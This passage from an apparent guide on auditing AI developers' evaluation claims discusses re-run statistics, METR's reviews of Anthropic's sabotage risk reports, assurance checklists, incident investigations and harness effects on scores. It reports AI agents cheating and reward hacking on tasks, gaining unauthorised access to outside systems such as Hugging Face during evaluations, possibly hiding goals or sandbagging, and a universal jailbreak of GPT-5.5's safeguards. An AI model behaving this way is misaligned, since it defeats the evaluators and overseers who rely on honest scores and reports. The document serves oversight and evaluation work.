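| Not solved in the developer's run | 26 | 134 | 160 |
| Total | 56 | 144 | 200 |

The two runs had the same outcome on 164 tasks, which give no information about which run did better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 36. If only chance separated the runs, each of these 36 tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, and we would expect the re-run to do better on 18, with a standard deviation of 3. It did better on 26, which is 8 more than expected, so z = 8 / 3 = 2.67. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

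The paired test is more sensitive because it removes the variation in difficulty between tasks, which is the same in both runs. The first test counts that variation as noise. The paired test requires results for each task, which is another reason for the evaluator to ask for more than the total.

A z of 2.67 means something other than luck probably differed between the runs, but it doesn't identify the cause or show which run was right. The paired test also assumes that luck affects each task separately. A server fault that ruined twenty tasks at once in the developer's run could produce a large z even if the model and harness were identical.

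Averaging the two scores would turn an unexplained disagreement into a pass, because the average is 24%, just below the threshold. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors who find that two sources of evidence conflict must do whatever work is necessary to resolve the conflict and consider its effect on the rest of the audit.

The evaluator should start with the 26 tasks solved only in the re-run and read both transcripts for each. If the developer's attempts ran out of time, its 20% figure is too low, and its results from other tests on the same harness may be too low as well. If the re-run's successes came from shortcuts, its 28% figure is too high. The runs may also differ in settings, model versions and graders in ways neither team noticed.

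After correcting the cause, the evaluator should run all 200 tasks again several times, with the number of runs fixed in advance. Re-running just the 160 tasks that the developer's model failed could only raise the score, because the model would pass some of them by luck and the 40 tasks it originally passed would not be retested.

If nobody can find the cause, the evaluator should decline to vouch for the 20% and report both scores. Neither run alone settles the comparison with the threshold. If we treat the 200 tasks as a sample from all the tasks the developer might have set, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 14% to 26% for the developer's run and 22% to 34% for the re-run. Genuine successes should still count for more than failures here. If the 26 extra solutions are sound and the model reached them under the agreed conditions, the developer can't keep citing 20% as the best the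 model can do.

### Recording what nobody checked

An evaluator seldom has time to finish every step, and it is easy to forget the gaps once the main result is clear. The best protection is a record that the evaluator keeps during the work. For the invented case, before anyone has explained the disagreement, it might look like this:

| Step | Work done | Still unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the claim | Agreed in writing with the developer | Whether 25% is a sensible threshold |
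| Confirm the model | Matched the version identifier to the planned release | Whether the developer changes the model before release |
| Obtain all runs | Compared the list of runs with the computing logs | Any runs on machines that those logs don't cover |
| Recompute the score | Recounted all 200 marks | Nothing |
| Re-grade transcripts | Marked 60 random failures, found no errors | The other 100 failures and all 40 successes |
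| Re-run the test | Ran all 200 tasks once; the model solved 56 | Why the result differs from the developer's |

For every gap, the evaluator should ask whether an unfavorable finding could reverse the result. Based on the sampling calculation, the 100 remaining failures probably couldn't reverse it, but the unexplained disagreement could, so the evaluator can't vouch for the figure until the disagreement is explained. The record should also give the reason for each gap, because a step the developer refused to allow is more worrying than one the evaluator ran out of time for.

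This step has failed if a reader of the conclusion would assume more checking than took place. Saying that the evaluator "verified the results" would mislead here even without the disagreement, because it suggests that somebody checked all the marks.

### How crash testers use carmakers' own results

In car safety, an outside evaluator accepts some of the companies' own tests. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded entirely by car insurers and their associations, has run crash tests and rated cars since 1995. In March 2006 it began basing some ratings on crash tests that carmakers had run themselves, as Insurance Journal reported in *Institute’s Revamp of Crash Tests Puts Manufacturers in Driver’s Seat* (2006).

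IIHS began accepting carmakers' own frontal crash tests only once the test had become easy to pass, when 88 of the 106 current designs had the top rating of "good" and none was "poor". A carmaker could submit its own test only for a redesigned model whose predecessor IIHS had tested and rated good, and IIHS still tested models with major changes in size, weight or body style. The carmakers supplied measurements, crash-dummy readings and video, but IIHS engineers assigned the ratings. Of the nine vehicles in the first round, eight were rated good and one, the Chevrolet Impala, was rated "acceptable".

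IIHS also crashed some of the cars itself as an audit. Its engineers chose the Buick Lucerne for the first one, and the results confirmed the manufacturer's data. In 2008, it audited Honda's test of the 2009 Fit. The results of both tests appear in its 2018 advisory, along with how much the same measurements had varied when IIHS repeated tests on identical models:

| Measurement | Honda's test | IIHS's audit | Difference | Variation in repeated tests |
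|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footrest pushed in (cm) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Left toepan pushed in (cm) | 5 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Centre toepan pushed in (cm) | 5 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Brake pedal pushed in (cm) | 7 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Head injury score | 335 | 264 | 71 | 17 to 73 |

Most of the differences were within the variation that IIHS had seen before, but the centre toepan (the panel in front of the driver's feet) moved 8 cm further in the audit, slightly outside that range. The audit car also deformed at least as much as Honda's in every structural measurement. A single pair of crashes can't show whether this was chance or whether Honda's car was slightly stronger. The rating was good in both tests, so the audit supported the rating better than it supported the individual figures. Similarly, an AI evaluator's re-run could support a developer's conclusion better than its exact score, if the new score is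 different but still far below the threshold.

The programme still exists. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) lists verified manufacturer data as one of three sources of the ratings, along with IIHS's own tests and ratings of vehicles with the same structure. It is less clear how often audits take place. IIHS's *Challenge accepted* (2018) describes ratings based on carmakers' tests as "subject to occasional audit tests". Its *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) details the data carmakers must submit but doesn't mention audits, and IIHS replaced that policy in August 2025, according to its *Passenger vehicle test protocols and technical information*.

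Under the 2024 policy, which of its own results a carmaker could submit depended partly on its track record with IIHS. An established carmaker could submit results for most tests of a redesigned model, but for fewer tests of an entirely new one. A carmaker with no history at IIHS could submit only its result for the passenger-side test in a narrow frontal crash, and only after the car had done well in IIHS's own test of the driver's side. IIHS did not accept any carmaker's results for the updated frontal test it had introduced in 2022.

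AI evaluators could adopt some of these rules by insisting on running any new type of test themselves and accepting a developer's own results only on tests where they had checked its earlier work. IIHS's *About our tests* explains that the institute buys the cars for its own tests from dealers, like any other customer. The manufacturer therefore can't supply a specially prepared one. AI evaluators could get similar protection by repeating a few tests on the public model after release.

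A track record means less in AI, though. Carmakers design new cars with the crash test in mind, so a good rating for one car is a reason to expect a good rating for its successor. AI developers try to make each model more capable than the last, so a model that scores low on a dangerous capability may be followed by one that scores higher. An old score therefore can't replace a test of the new model, even if the developer's past honesty can justify fewer checks on its records.

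AI evaluators also should not copy the way IIHS handles data. Under the 2024 policy, once IIHS had settled a rating, it destroyed the carmakers' detailed data and kept only summary figures. This protects commercial secrets, and a car is still available for another crash test. But a developer may withdraw an AI model within months, and the transcripts may then be the only way to check its score under a different marking rule.

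## Reviewing a developer's case without re-running its tests

A re-run can confirm that a model solves 40 tasks out of 200, but many safety claims depend on more than a score. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. The argument relied on test results, how Anthropic had trained the model, its monitoring of the model in use, and what its staff thought the model could do. METR reviewed this argument in March 2026 without repeating Anthropic's tests. The review is a good example of what an outsider can find by reading and asking questions, because METR published two versions of it and corrected one of its statements two months later.

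### What METR received and how it rated the argument

On 11 February METR received Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report, along with a draft review by the Anthropic team that stress-tests such arguments internally. METR's reviewers could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the document. They asked more than two dozen questions, some of which took several rounds of messages.

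The review also included some evidence that METR had collected itself. While measuring the model's time horizon for other purposes, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR warns that its infrastructure and its methods of detecting cheating differed between the two. Nearly everything it knew about training and monitoring came from Anthropic.

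METR gave each major claim three ratings. Adequacy of information covers whether Anthropic presented its evidence clearly and left no easy questions open. Analytical rigour covers whether the reasoning supports the claim. The third rating is METR's own agreement with the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere. In the first two ratings, a "significant issue" creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't affect the key conclusion. A "critical issue" would make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion, and METR found none.

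| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | Information | Rigour | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall: the risk of a catastrophe enabled by the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree |
| 1. Models trained by current practices are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| 2. Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
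| 3. The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment | Sufficient | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| 4. Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree |

The second claim is weak evidence without the third. METR could easily agree that the assessment had found nothing, but a model that can hide its goals would produce the same result. METR suspected that Opus 4.6 could often recognise an artificial test scenario and behave accordingly. It also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it thought the assessment might have missed more.

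METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had offered very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and said it would have been less confident otherwise. Anyone who reports only that METR agreed with Anthropic therefore credits Anthropic's argument with evidence that METR found elsewhere.

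### The survey in which 0 of 16 said yes

Anthropic's main evidence of an upper limit was a survey of its staff. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed that improving the model's tools and surrounding software could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR compared this figure with the more detailed account in the model's system card. Three participants had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic then followed up with these five, and METR wrote that all of them changed their answers.

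The original answers were public, so any careful reader could have found the discrepancy. METR called it a minor issue but worried that the follow-up might have pressured the five.

In May, METR published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, which also relied on the survey. This time Anthropic had shared the survey questions and more detail on the follow-up. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* revised the count again, noting that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted that person as a no because he or she "was clearly answering something different". The accurate result was fifteen participants who put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one who gave no direct answer.

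METR's March statement that all five had changed their answers was therefore wrong. METR had passed on one overstatement by Anthropic in the same passage in which it corrected another. It could have avoided this only by seeing the individual responses, and even in May it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

The survey's answer choices were a bigger problem than the miscount. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all sixteen participants had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported 0 of 16, although few people would call a 40% chance very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

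The follow-up was also one-sided, because Anthropic went back only to the people whose answers implied more risk. Someone who had misread the question and answered no would have kept that answer, so the correction could only lower the count. METR found the wording slanted too, since one table in the survey was about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. It also doubted that people can judge such things well, because software developers in its own experiments had misjudged how much AI affected their work.

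### Facts that METR learned only in private

Some of METR's findings came from private correspondence. One concerned SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models, but later told METR that the experiments had methodological flaws and that the model's true performance was probably lower.

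The flaw in this test meant the model was probably less skilled at concealment than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Both adjustments make sense. A mistake that makes a model look more dangerous than it is suggests that the developer's checking was imperfect, though not that the developer slanted its results, and the next mistake could make a model look safer than it is.

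Anthropic also gave METR private information about an automated scan of its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns from rewards. The scan looked for tasks that reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic said the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, and that people had done a basic check of those. METR had rated the lack of information about the scan a significant issue, but lowered the rating to minor after seeing more of the results.

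Such exchanges make a review better informed but harder for others to check. METR marked where private information had influenced its review, so readers know which judgments depend on Anthropic's word. But it did not assess whether each fact Anthropic had shared should have been published. Readers of Anthropic's report would have seen the doubtful SHADE-Arena result without the warning, and would have learned of the problem only by reading METR's review.

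### When the reviewer improves the report

METR dropped eight issues after Anthropic revised its report, two of them significant. One was METR's objection that the argument for Anthropic's first claim treated reinforcement learning as the main way a model could acquire dangerous goals, when other stages of training could produce them too. The other was that Anthropic should state what abilities sabotage would require, ideally in a form that a test could contradict.

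In its review of the February version, METR only "mostly" agreed with the first claim and found significant issues in the reasoning. For the March version, it agreed fully and rated the reasoning sufficient. The model and METR's evidence about the model's cheating had not changed. The rating improved because of changes to Anthropic's report and what the company told METR in between.

A developer can properly fix its argument after fair criticism, but METR was now judging a text it had helped to shape. Accountants call this a self-review threat. A reviewer who has asked for a paragraph is likely to be satisfied once the developer adds it.

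The corrected report can also look better than it is. Suppose a first draft contains 20 flaws and the reviewer catches 10. The developer fixes those, so the final review contains no criticisms even though 10 flaws remain. Someone who reads only the final review won't see the original criticisms, which could have led them to suspect that there were more flaws to find.

METR's practice on this point has improved. For its first review of this kind, in October 2025, it disclosed only how many issues an earlier version had contained. In March 2026 it published both versions and a list of the issues it had removed. In May, METR recommended that readers use the original version, which described Anthropic's report as METR had received it. The updated version was odd because METR wrote it for revisions it expected Anthropic to make but had not yet seen in public.

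Publishing both versions also lets readers see changes that the list of removed issues doesn't cover. In February METR wrote that Opus 4.6 differed enough from Opus 4.5 in scale and training that the older model's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one. In March METR called the differences only "plausibly" large enough for this to be true. It also dropped its request for experiments showing that changes of this size leave a model's alignment intact. METR said it had updated the text of a few issues, but readers have to compare the two versions to find out how.

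A reviewer that helps a developer improve its argument can still judge the conclusion independently, provided it was prepared to reject the revised version. But the revised version isn't evidence of how well the developer reasons unaided. To assess that, readers need the reviewer's first verdict, or a second reviewer that took no part in the revision.

### The pilot review and the May review

The October 2025 pilot covered Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. It lasted about ten weeks and went further into Anthropic's records than the March review. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared sample data from its alignment tests and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 fell below one of the company's capability thresholds. METR was also allowed to talk to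 Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of the model.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models |
| Main evidence from Anthropic | Full report, internal review, sample test data, written assurances, one staff interview | Full report, draft internal review, answers to questions | Supplementary document with the survey questions, plus material from March |
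| METR's view of the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| METR's view of the argument | Mostly adequate | Weak in several places | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |
| Issues before and after revision | 23, then 12, some of them new | Eight removed | Two removed |

METR agreed with Anthropic all three times, but its agreement rested less and less on Anthropic's argument. In the pilot, METR thought the evidence for the argument's essential parts was rigorous enough to support the conclusion. By May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own test results and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any risky field of science.

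These two supports are not equally available to every reviewer, because a review done before release can't draw on months of public use. If METR had reviewed the same argument the day before launch, it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the issues critical.

METR's most important objection in May needed no private data. Anthropic had argued that risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that progress could speed up enormously without full automation, if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

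METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says people still controlled the research, with AI models working mainly as their assistants. The report shows that the gap METR had identified by argument alone was real, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4.6, because it covered newer, unreleased models.

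The depth of METR's reviews has continued to vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of its August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". METR's November report drew on far more material, including interviews with staff. It compared the public and private versions of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The two reviews covered different subjects, so their findings don't conflict. But a reviewer who had seen only the public version could not have discovered the understatement.

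### The assurance checklist

Evaluators cannot learn some facts about a model even by running it. In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR addressed this with an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that the evaluator needs and only the developer can confirm. The developer states whether it can confirm each one and briefly explains its answer. METR gave Anthropic a similar list in the pilot review and published the questions but not the answers.

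| What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability | A low score could hide an ability that further training would bring back |
| Nobody had rewarded or penalised the model for how its written reasoning looked | Reviewers could be reading harmless reasoning that the model had learned to display |
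| Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose, even in earlier versions, and the monitoring should have caught it | Test scores could understate what the model can do |
| METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company | A capability could appear only with tools that METR lacked |
| Anthropic knew of nothing else that was essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities | METR could miss a problem because it never thought to ask about it |

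The checklist still relies on inquiry, the weakest kind of audit evidence, but it is better than an informal conversation. Its statements are specific enough to be false, so a developer that misled METR could not later blame a misunderstanding. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which gave anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object. But the answers are unpublished, so people outside the two organisations can't hold Anthropic to them.

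Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Such pressure matters because a model's written reasoning helps overseers only if the model hasn't learned to keep bad intentions out of it. Anthropic revised parts of its report, and METR cited the pressure when it questioned whether Opus 4 would reveal misaligned goals in its reasoning.

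The original answer seems to have been an honest mistake caused by miscommunication inside Anthropic. Several checklist items cover only problems the developer knows about, so a company can truthfully confirm them without having looked for any. METR's follow-up was useful because it led someone to check.

METR also tried to check the answers against what individual employees believed. It got permission to interview staff who had not seen the company's responses, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. By the time METR published, it had done one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence. If a fifth of the relevant staff knew that an answer was false and would say so, interviewing one randomly chosen person would have only a 20% chance of revealing this. Interviewing ten would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Volunteers also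 aren't a random sample, although METR was allowed to approach other employees too.

Part of Anthropic's argument was that a model only modestly bigger than its predecessor shouldn't be dramatically more capable. Anthropic shared estimates of the effective computing power used to train each model, but METR could not verify them. METR's agreement that the argument also covered Opus 4.1 depended on information that Anthropic redacted from the public report.

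The pilot review relied on Anthropic's good faith, and METR warned when it released the review that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the process. METR mentions neither a checklist nor staff interviews in its descriptions of the March and May reviews. A checklist takes little effort to repeat, so a reviewer should use one every time and at least publish which assumptions the developer declined to confirm.

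### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025, it chose to have its safety tests reviewed rather than re-run. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so testing the model as released would not have been enough. OpenAI therefore trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that an attacker could not bring the model up to the High threshold of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

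Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's method and results over several weeks. The gpt-oss model card lists 22 recommendations from the reviewers. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked highly urgent. Among other changes, it added training data and replaced an outdated virology test. Unlike METR's reviews of Anthropic, this review took place while the developer could still change the experiment, so the reviewers improved the measurement as well as the argument.

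In its 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI explained that the work needed large-scale training infrastructure that few organisations outside the big AI companies have. This is a good reason for outsiders to review the tests instead of re-running them. An outsider with a fraction of the computing power would have produced a weaker attack, and its failure would have been weak evidence of what a well-resourced attacker could achieve.

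Nobody outside OpenAI tested the central step, the training itself. If a fault in the training code had limited what the model learned, reviewers might have noticed odd results in the records, but they would have had no reason to look if the low score seemed plausible. Such an error matters more for an open-weight model because the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

OpenAI's reason also applies more to the training than to the testing. Once a developer has produced the most dangerous version it can, an outsider can run new tests on that version without large-scale training. The outsider could also ask the developer to repeat the training once, using a method the outsider specifies. The developer would still run the training, but it would no longer control every choice that might have kept the score low.

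### Investigating incidents from a developer's records

A reviewer may have to rely on the developer's records to establish what happened in the past. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR soon called for outsiders to lead or closely review the investigation of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR wanted, including permission to run the models involved and to analyse their training data.

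METR asked for more than transcripts because finding out why an agent behaved as it did, or whether it would have gone further in other circumstances, requires putting the same model in varied situations and tracing the behaviour back to its training.

METR published its own account on 26 August, with a title that describes the investigation as brief. It worked from OpenAI's records of the agents' activity, which included more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI had first said that the agents were trying to get the solutions to a benchmark, but METR concluded that they seemed to want mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. An outsider who reads the developer's records can therefore reach a different explanation from the developer's. The difference matters for prevention in this case because locking away the answers would not remove an agent's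 interest in the scorer.

This explanation is still less certain than the record of events. The agents' written reasoning is evidence of their motives only as far as it reflects what drove them, which is the same assumption the pilot checklist tried to protect. Any investigation of this kind also depends on the developer having kept complete records and handed them all over.

The main problem at Anthropic was an incomplete search for incidents. In July the company reported that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth in August. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, they noticed a set that the first search had missed. It contained an incident from January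 involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

METR helped uncover an incident before it read any of the missing transcripts. A developer that must hand over a complete set of records has to work out what that set includes, and may then discover that its earlier search was incomplete.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The company found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. However, a Claude model was judging the behaviour of other Claude models. METR had recommended in its March review that important scans use several different language models, with people checking their judgments, because a single system might miss the same kind of problem every time. METR could test the result with fairly little effort by reading a random sample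 of the transcripts that the first scan passed over and another of those that Claude cleared.

The Indian Express notes that METR's inquiry into the incidents at Anthropic, announced in September, is separate from its November report on the speed of research there. METR does not seem to have published findings from the inquiry by late November 2026. So far, the public has Anthropic's account of the four incidents, and the only known result of the outside inquiry is the one that Anthropic found while preparing for it.

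## Running the evaluator's own tests

An evaluator who designs, runs and scores a test doesn't need the developer's account of what the model did. Before a release, though, only the developer can supply the model, and it usually controls many of the test conditions too. For the test of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR ran in June 2026, OpenAI supplied:

- the final version of the model, and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards
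- the model's raw chain of thought
- a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a harness
- updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR supplied the tasks, its own harness and the scoring rules. OpenAI did not give METR access to the model's internal workings or let it train the model further, so METR could study only what the model wrote and did.

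### What to ask the developer for

An evaluator that runs its own tests can depend on the developer for six things. It should ask for each in writing before the work starts and record any refusal.

| Input | What to ask for | What a refusal does to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version due for release, plus a "helpful-only" version without training to refuse harmful requests | The finding covers only the version the evaluator had, and refusals may explain a low score |
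| Time | At least 20 working days, or longer if the evaluator has to build new tests | The evaluator can report the dangers it found but has little basis for saying there are no others |
| Safeguard settings | The ability to switch filters on and off | Nobody can tell whether the model lacked the skill or a filter blocked it |
| Reasoning traces | The raw chain of thought for every attempt | The evaluator may miss cheating or deliberate failure, so the score could be wrong in either direction |
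| Harness guidance | The developer's written advice and the best score it has reached itself | The score is only a lower bound on what a capable user could achieve |
| Test queries | Freedom to write its own | The safeguards have passed only on queries that their developer chose |

A developer's refusal of an evaluator's testing request weakens a reassuring conclusion more than an alarming one, because poor test conditions can explain why a model failed a task but not why it succeeded.

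The UK institute's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards shows the same asymmetry for test queries. According to OpenAI, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. They used Codex to build a harness that applied the pattern to malicious cyber queries OpenAI had provided. Their success was convincing even though OpenAI had chosen the queries, but a failure would have shown only that the safeguards held on OpenAI's own selection.

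Time is often the scarcest of the six. The figure of 20 working days comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. That may be too short for even one of METR's standard measurements, which typically take at least one to two weeks according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR tunes its harness on a small set of tasks, then makes six attempts at each task in a larger set, about 1,000 attempts in all. These attempts should take about a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or tasks need fixing, and people have to review suspicious attempts afterwards.

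A longer test causes delay, and the developer may change the model while the evaluator is still working. Evaluators can also gain time by testing a similar "proxy" model that is available earlier. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing this way, although it acknowledges that nobody has settled how similar a proxy must be. Before its staff receive a model, they also write down the tasks, the scoring rules and the form the headline claims will take, and have colleagues review the plan. This saves time and makes it harder for a developer's later suggestions to alter the test unnoticed.

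### Why one set of attempts gave three time horizons

To calculate a time horizon, METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is 50%.

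An invented example shows why the treatment of cheating matters. A model makes 100 attempts at four-hour tasks and succeeds honestly in 80. It also makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, where it succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. The table gives the horizon under each scoring rule, next to METR's actual estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success on the invented 16-hour tasks | Invented horizon | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
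|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 40 of 100 | 12 hours | 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave out | 40 of 70 | 23 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | 70 of 100 | 141 hours | More than 270 hours |

The 141-hour horizon is almost nine times the length of the longest task in the example, so the data don't show how the model would do on a task that long. The curve declines so slowly that it doesn't reach 50% until 141 hours.

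METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and two of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol exceed that limit. The estimate that excludes cheating attempts also has a very wide confidence interval, because the exclusion left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The 11.3-hour estimate follows METR's standard rule, but it treats every task the model cheated on as one it could not have solved honestly, when it might have solved some of them. Its confidence interval also extends well past 16 hours.

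All three figures depend on METR detecting the cheating, since an undetected shortcut counts as a success. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is partly a result of METR's own test design. An evaluator with enough time could close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, which would be better than choosing between scoring rules. METR instead relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

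Human review also mattered for GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that it lowered METR's estimate from about 13 hours to about 6. METR finds suspicious attempts with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then decide how to score them. The correction made GPT-5.4 look less capable, which would help a developer claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. An evaluator who searches hard for false successes but not for false failures will therefore unintentionally bias the result in the developer's favour.

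### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals a player has to work out without instructions. It allows an unusually clear comparison of what happens when different parties set the test conditions, although it doesn't test for a danger.

In July 2026, OpenAI publicly disputed its models' low scores on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarise old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

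Five weeks later, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% on the Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to keep. Astra scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

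These were the best scores on each harness, at different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter, so the harness alone made a difference of about 36 percentage points. Effort had a large effect on the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, but very little on the Provider Adapter, where the lowest score was 96.7%.

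Both scores are valid, and ARC Prize now reports both. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The higher score matters more for a claim that a model lacks some ability, since The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that any programmer who uses OpenAI's service can switch on the same features. If a cyber test had a gap this large, a model could score below a danger threshold on one harness and above it on the other.

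Mixing scores from the two harnesses produces a false comparison. Many accounts set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits that it published this comparison. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. The problem also affects other companies' models. Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on the benchmark to clearing every level.

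### Choosing a harness and checking the score

In May 2026, OpenAI published guidance that ties the choice of harness to the claim under test:

| Claim | Suitable harness | What the evaluator should report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can or cannot do a task | The strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably build | Tools, budget and why the set-up is a fair substitute for such a user's |
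| One model outperforms another | The same harness, or the same fixed set of harnesses, with equal budgets | The shared conditions and their known limitations |
| A safeguard resists attack | A set-up for the strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | The safeguards that were on, the attack strategy and the attacker's budget |

METR's time horizons are mainly evidence for the middle row, because METR uses a small set of reusable harnesses and reports when it changes them. They are weaker evidence for the top row, since a model might perform better with a harness built for it.

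OpenAI recommends describing a model's score as a lower bound if the model is still improving at the largest budget. It also wants evaluators to report the expected cost of each success. A model that solves a task once in 50 attempts has a success rate of 2%, but if each attempt costs $10, an attacker can expect to pay about $500 per success.

OpenAI also lists five problems that can make a score misleading, and they don't all push it in the same direction.

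| Problem | Effect on the score | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: the model exploits a shortcut | Too high | Read the transcripts of successes and report how each disputed one was scored |
| Contamination: the model has seen the task or can look up the answer | Too high | Use private or new tasks, and see whether the model can recite details of them |
| Refusals: the model declines the task | Too low | Count the refusals, and repeat the test on a helpful-only version |
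| Broken tasks: a file is missing or the grader rejects correct answers | Usually too low | Have a person solve the task in the same environment |
| Sandbagging: the model fails on purpose | Too low | Give it a reason to fail, compare its scores and read its reasoning |

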